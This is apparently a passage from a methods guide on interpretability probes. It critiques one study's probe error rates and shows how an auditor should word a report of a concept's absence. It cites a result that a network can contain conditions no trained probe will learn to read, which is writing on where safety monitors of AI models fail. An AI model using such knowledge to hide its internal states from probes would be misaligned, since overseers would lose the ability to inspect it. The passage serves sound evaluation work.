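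The appendix, by contrast, describes the MLP as trained on late layers. If so, its 83.4% error rate is hard to explain, because about 70% of the pairs in the benchmark are entailments, and a probe that always gave the more common answer would be wrong only about 30% of the time. The main text discusses both error rates as results of moving a probe between layers, so the appendix's description of the MLP may be wrong.

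In either case, the MLP's reversed answers predict the label, so the late activations must contain information about it. If the probe data had the benchmark's 70–30 balance, the initial uncertainty about the label was 0.88 bits. With an error rate of 83.4%, knowing the MLP's answer reduces that to at most 0.65 bits, so the answers provide at least 0.23 bits of information.

No row in the verdict table applies to this study. To reach a verdict, the researchers would have to train both probes on late layers, label the pairs by whether they contradict each other, and test on templates the probes haven't seen. As a positive control, they would also need a model known to recognise contradictions, and none of the 18 models they tested is a good candidate. The best was Qwen-3.5-4B-It, which recognised 78% of the entailments but only 47% of the contradictions.

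### Wording a report of absence

Even a complete set of checks can miss a concept that is present. Haralambiev (2026) proves in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain conditions that no efficiently trained probe, linear or nonlinear, will learn to read. A report should therefore state which probes, labels, layers, tokens and data the researchers tried, and how weak a signal they could have detected.

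For the timetable model trained without messages, the auditor could write:

> Using 600 new stories, we tested for the dispatcher's belief about the platform at the last three tokens of each statement in all 24 layers. We found no information about it. The linear probe was 51% accurate (95% interval: 47% to 55%), and so was an MLP with 64 hidden units. The MLP detected an artificial signal half as strong as "the train is late" in 19 of 20 runs. We may have missed weaker signals, other kinds of encoding and information at other tokens.

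For the model trained with messages, the wording has to be different:

> The activations contain enough information for an MLP to work out the dispatcher's belief with 94% accuracy. In the stories and layers we tested, we found no evidence that the model combines this information into a representation of that belief or uses one to predict what the dispatcher will do.

If the same pipeline had failed to find the known or planted concepts, the auditor should write:

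> Our probes did not find the concept, but they also missed comparable concepts that were present. We therefore draw no conclusion about whether the model has it.
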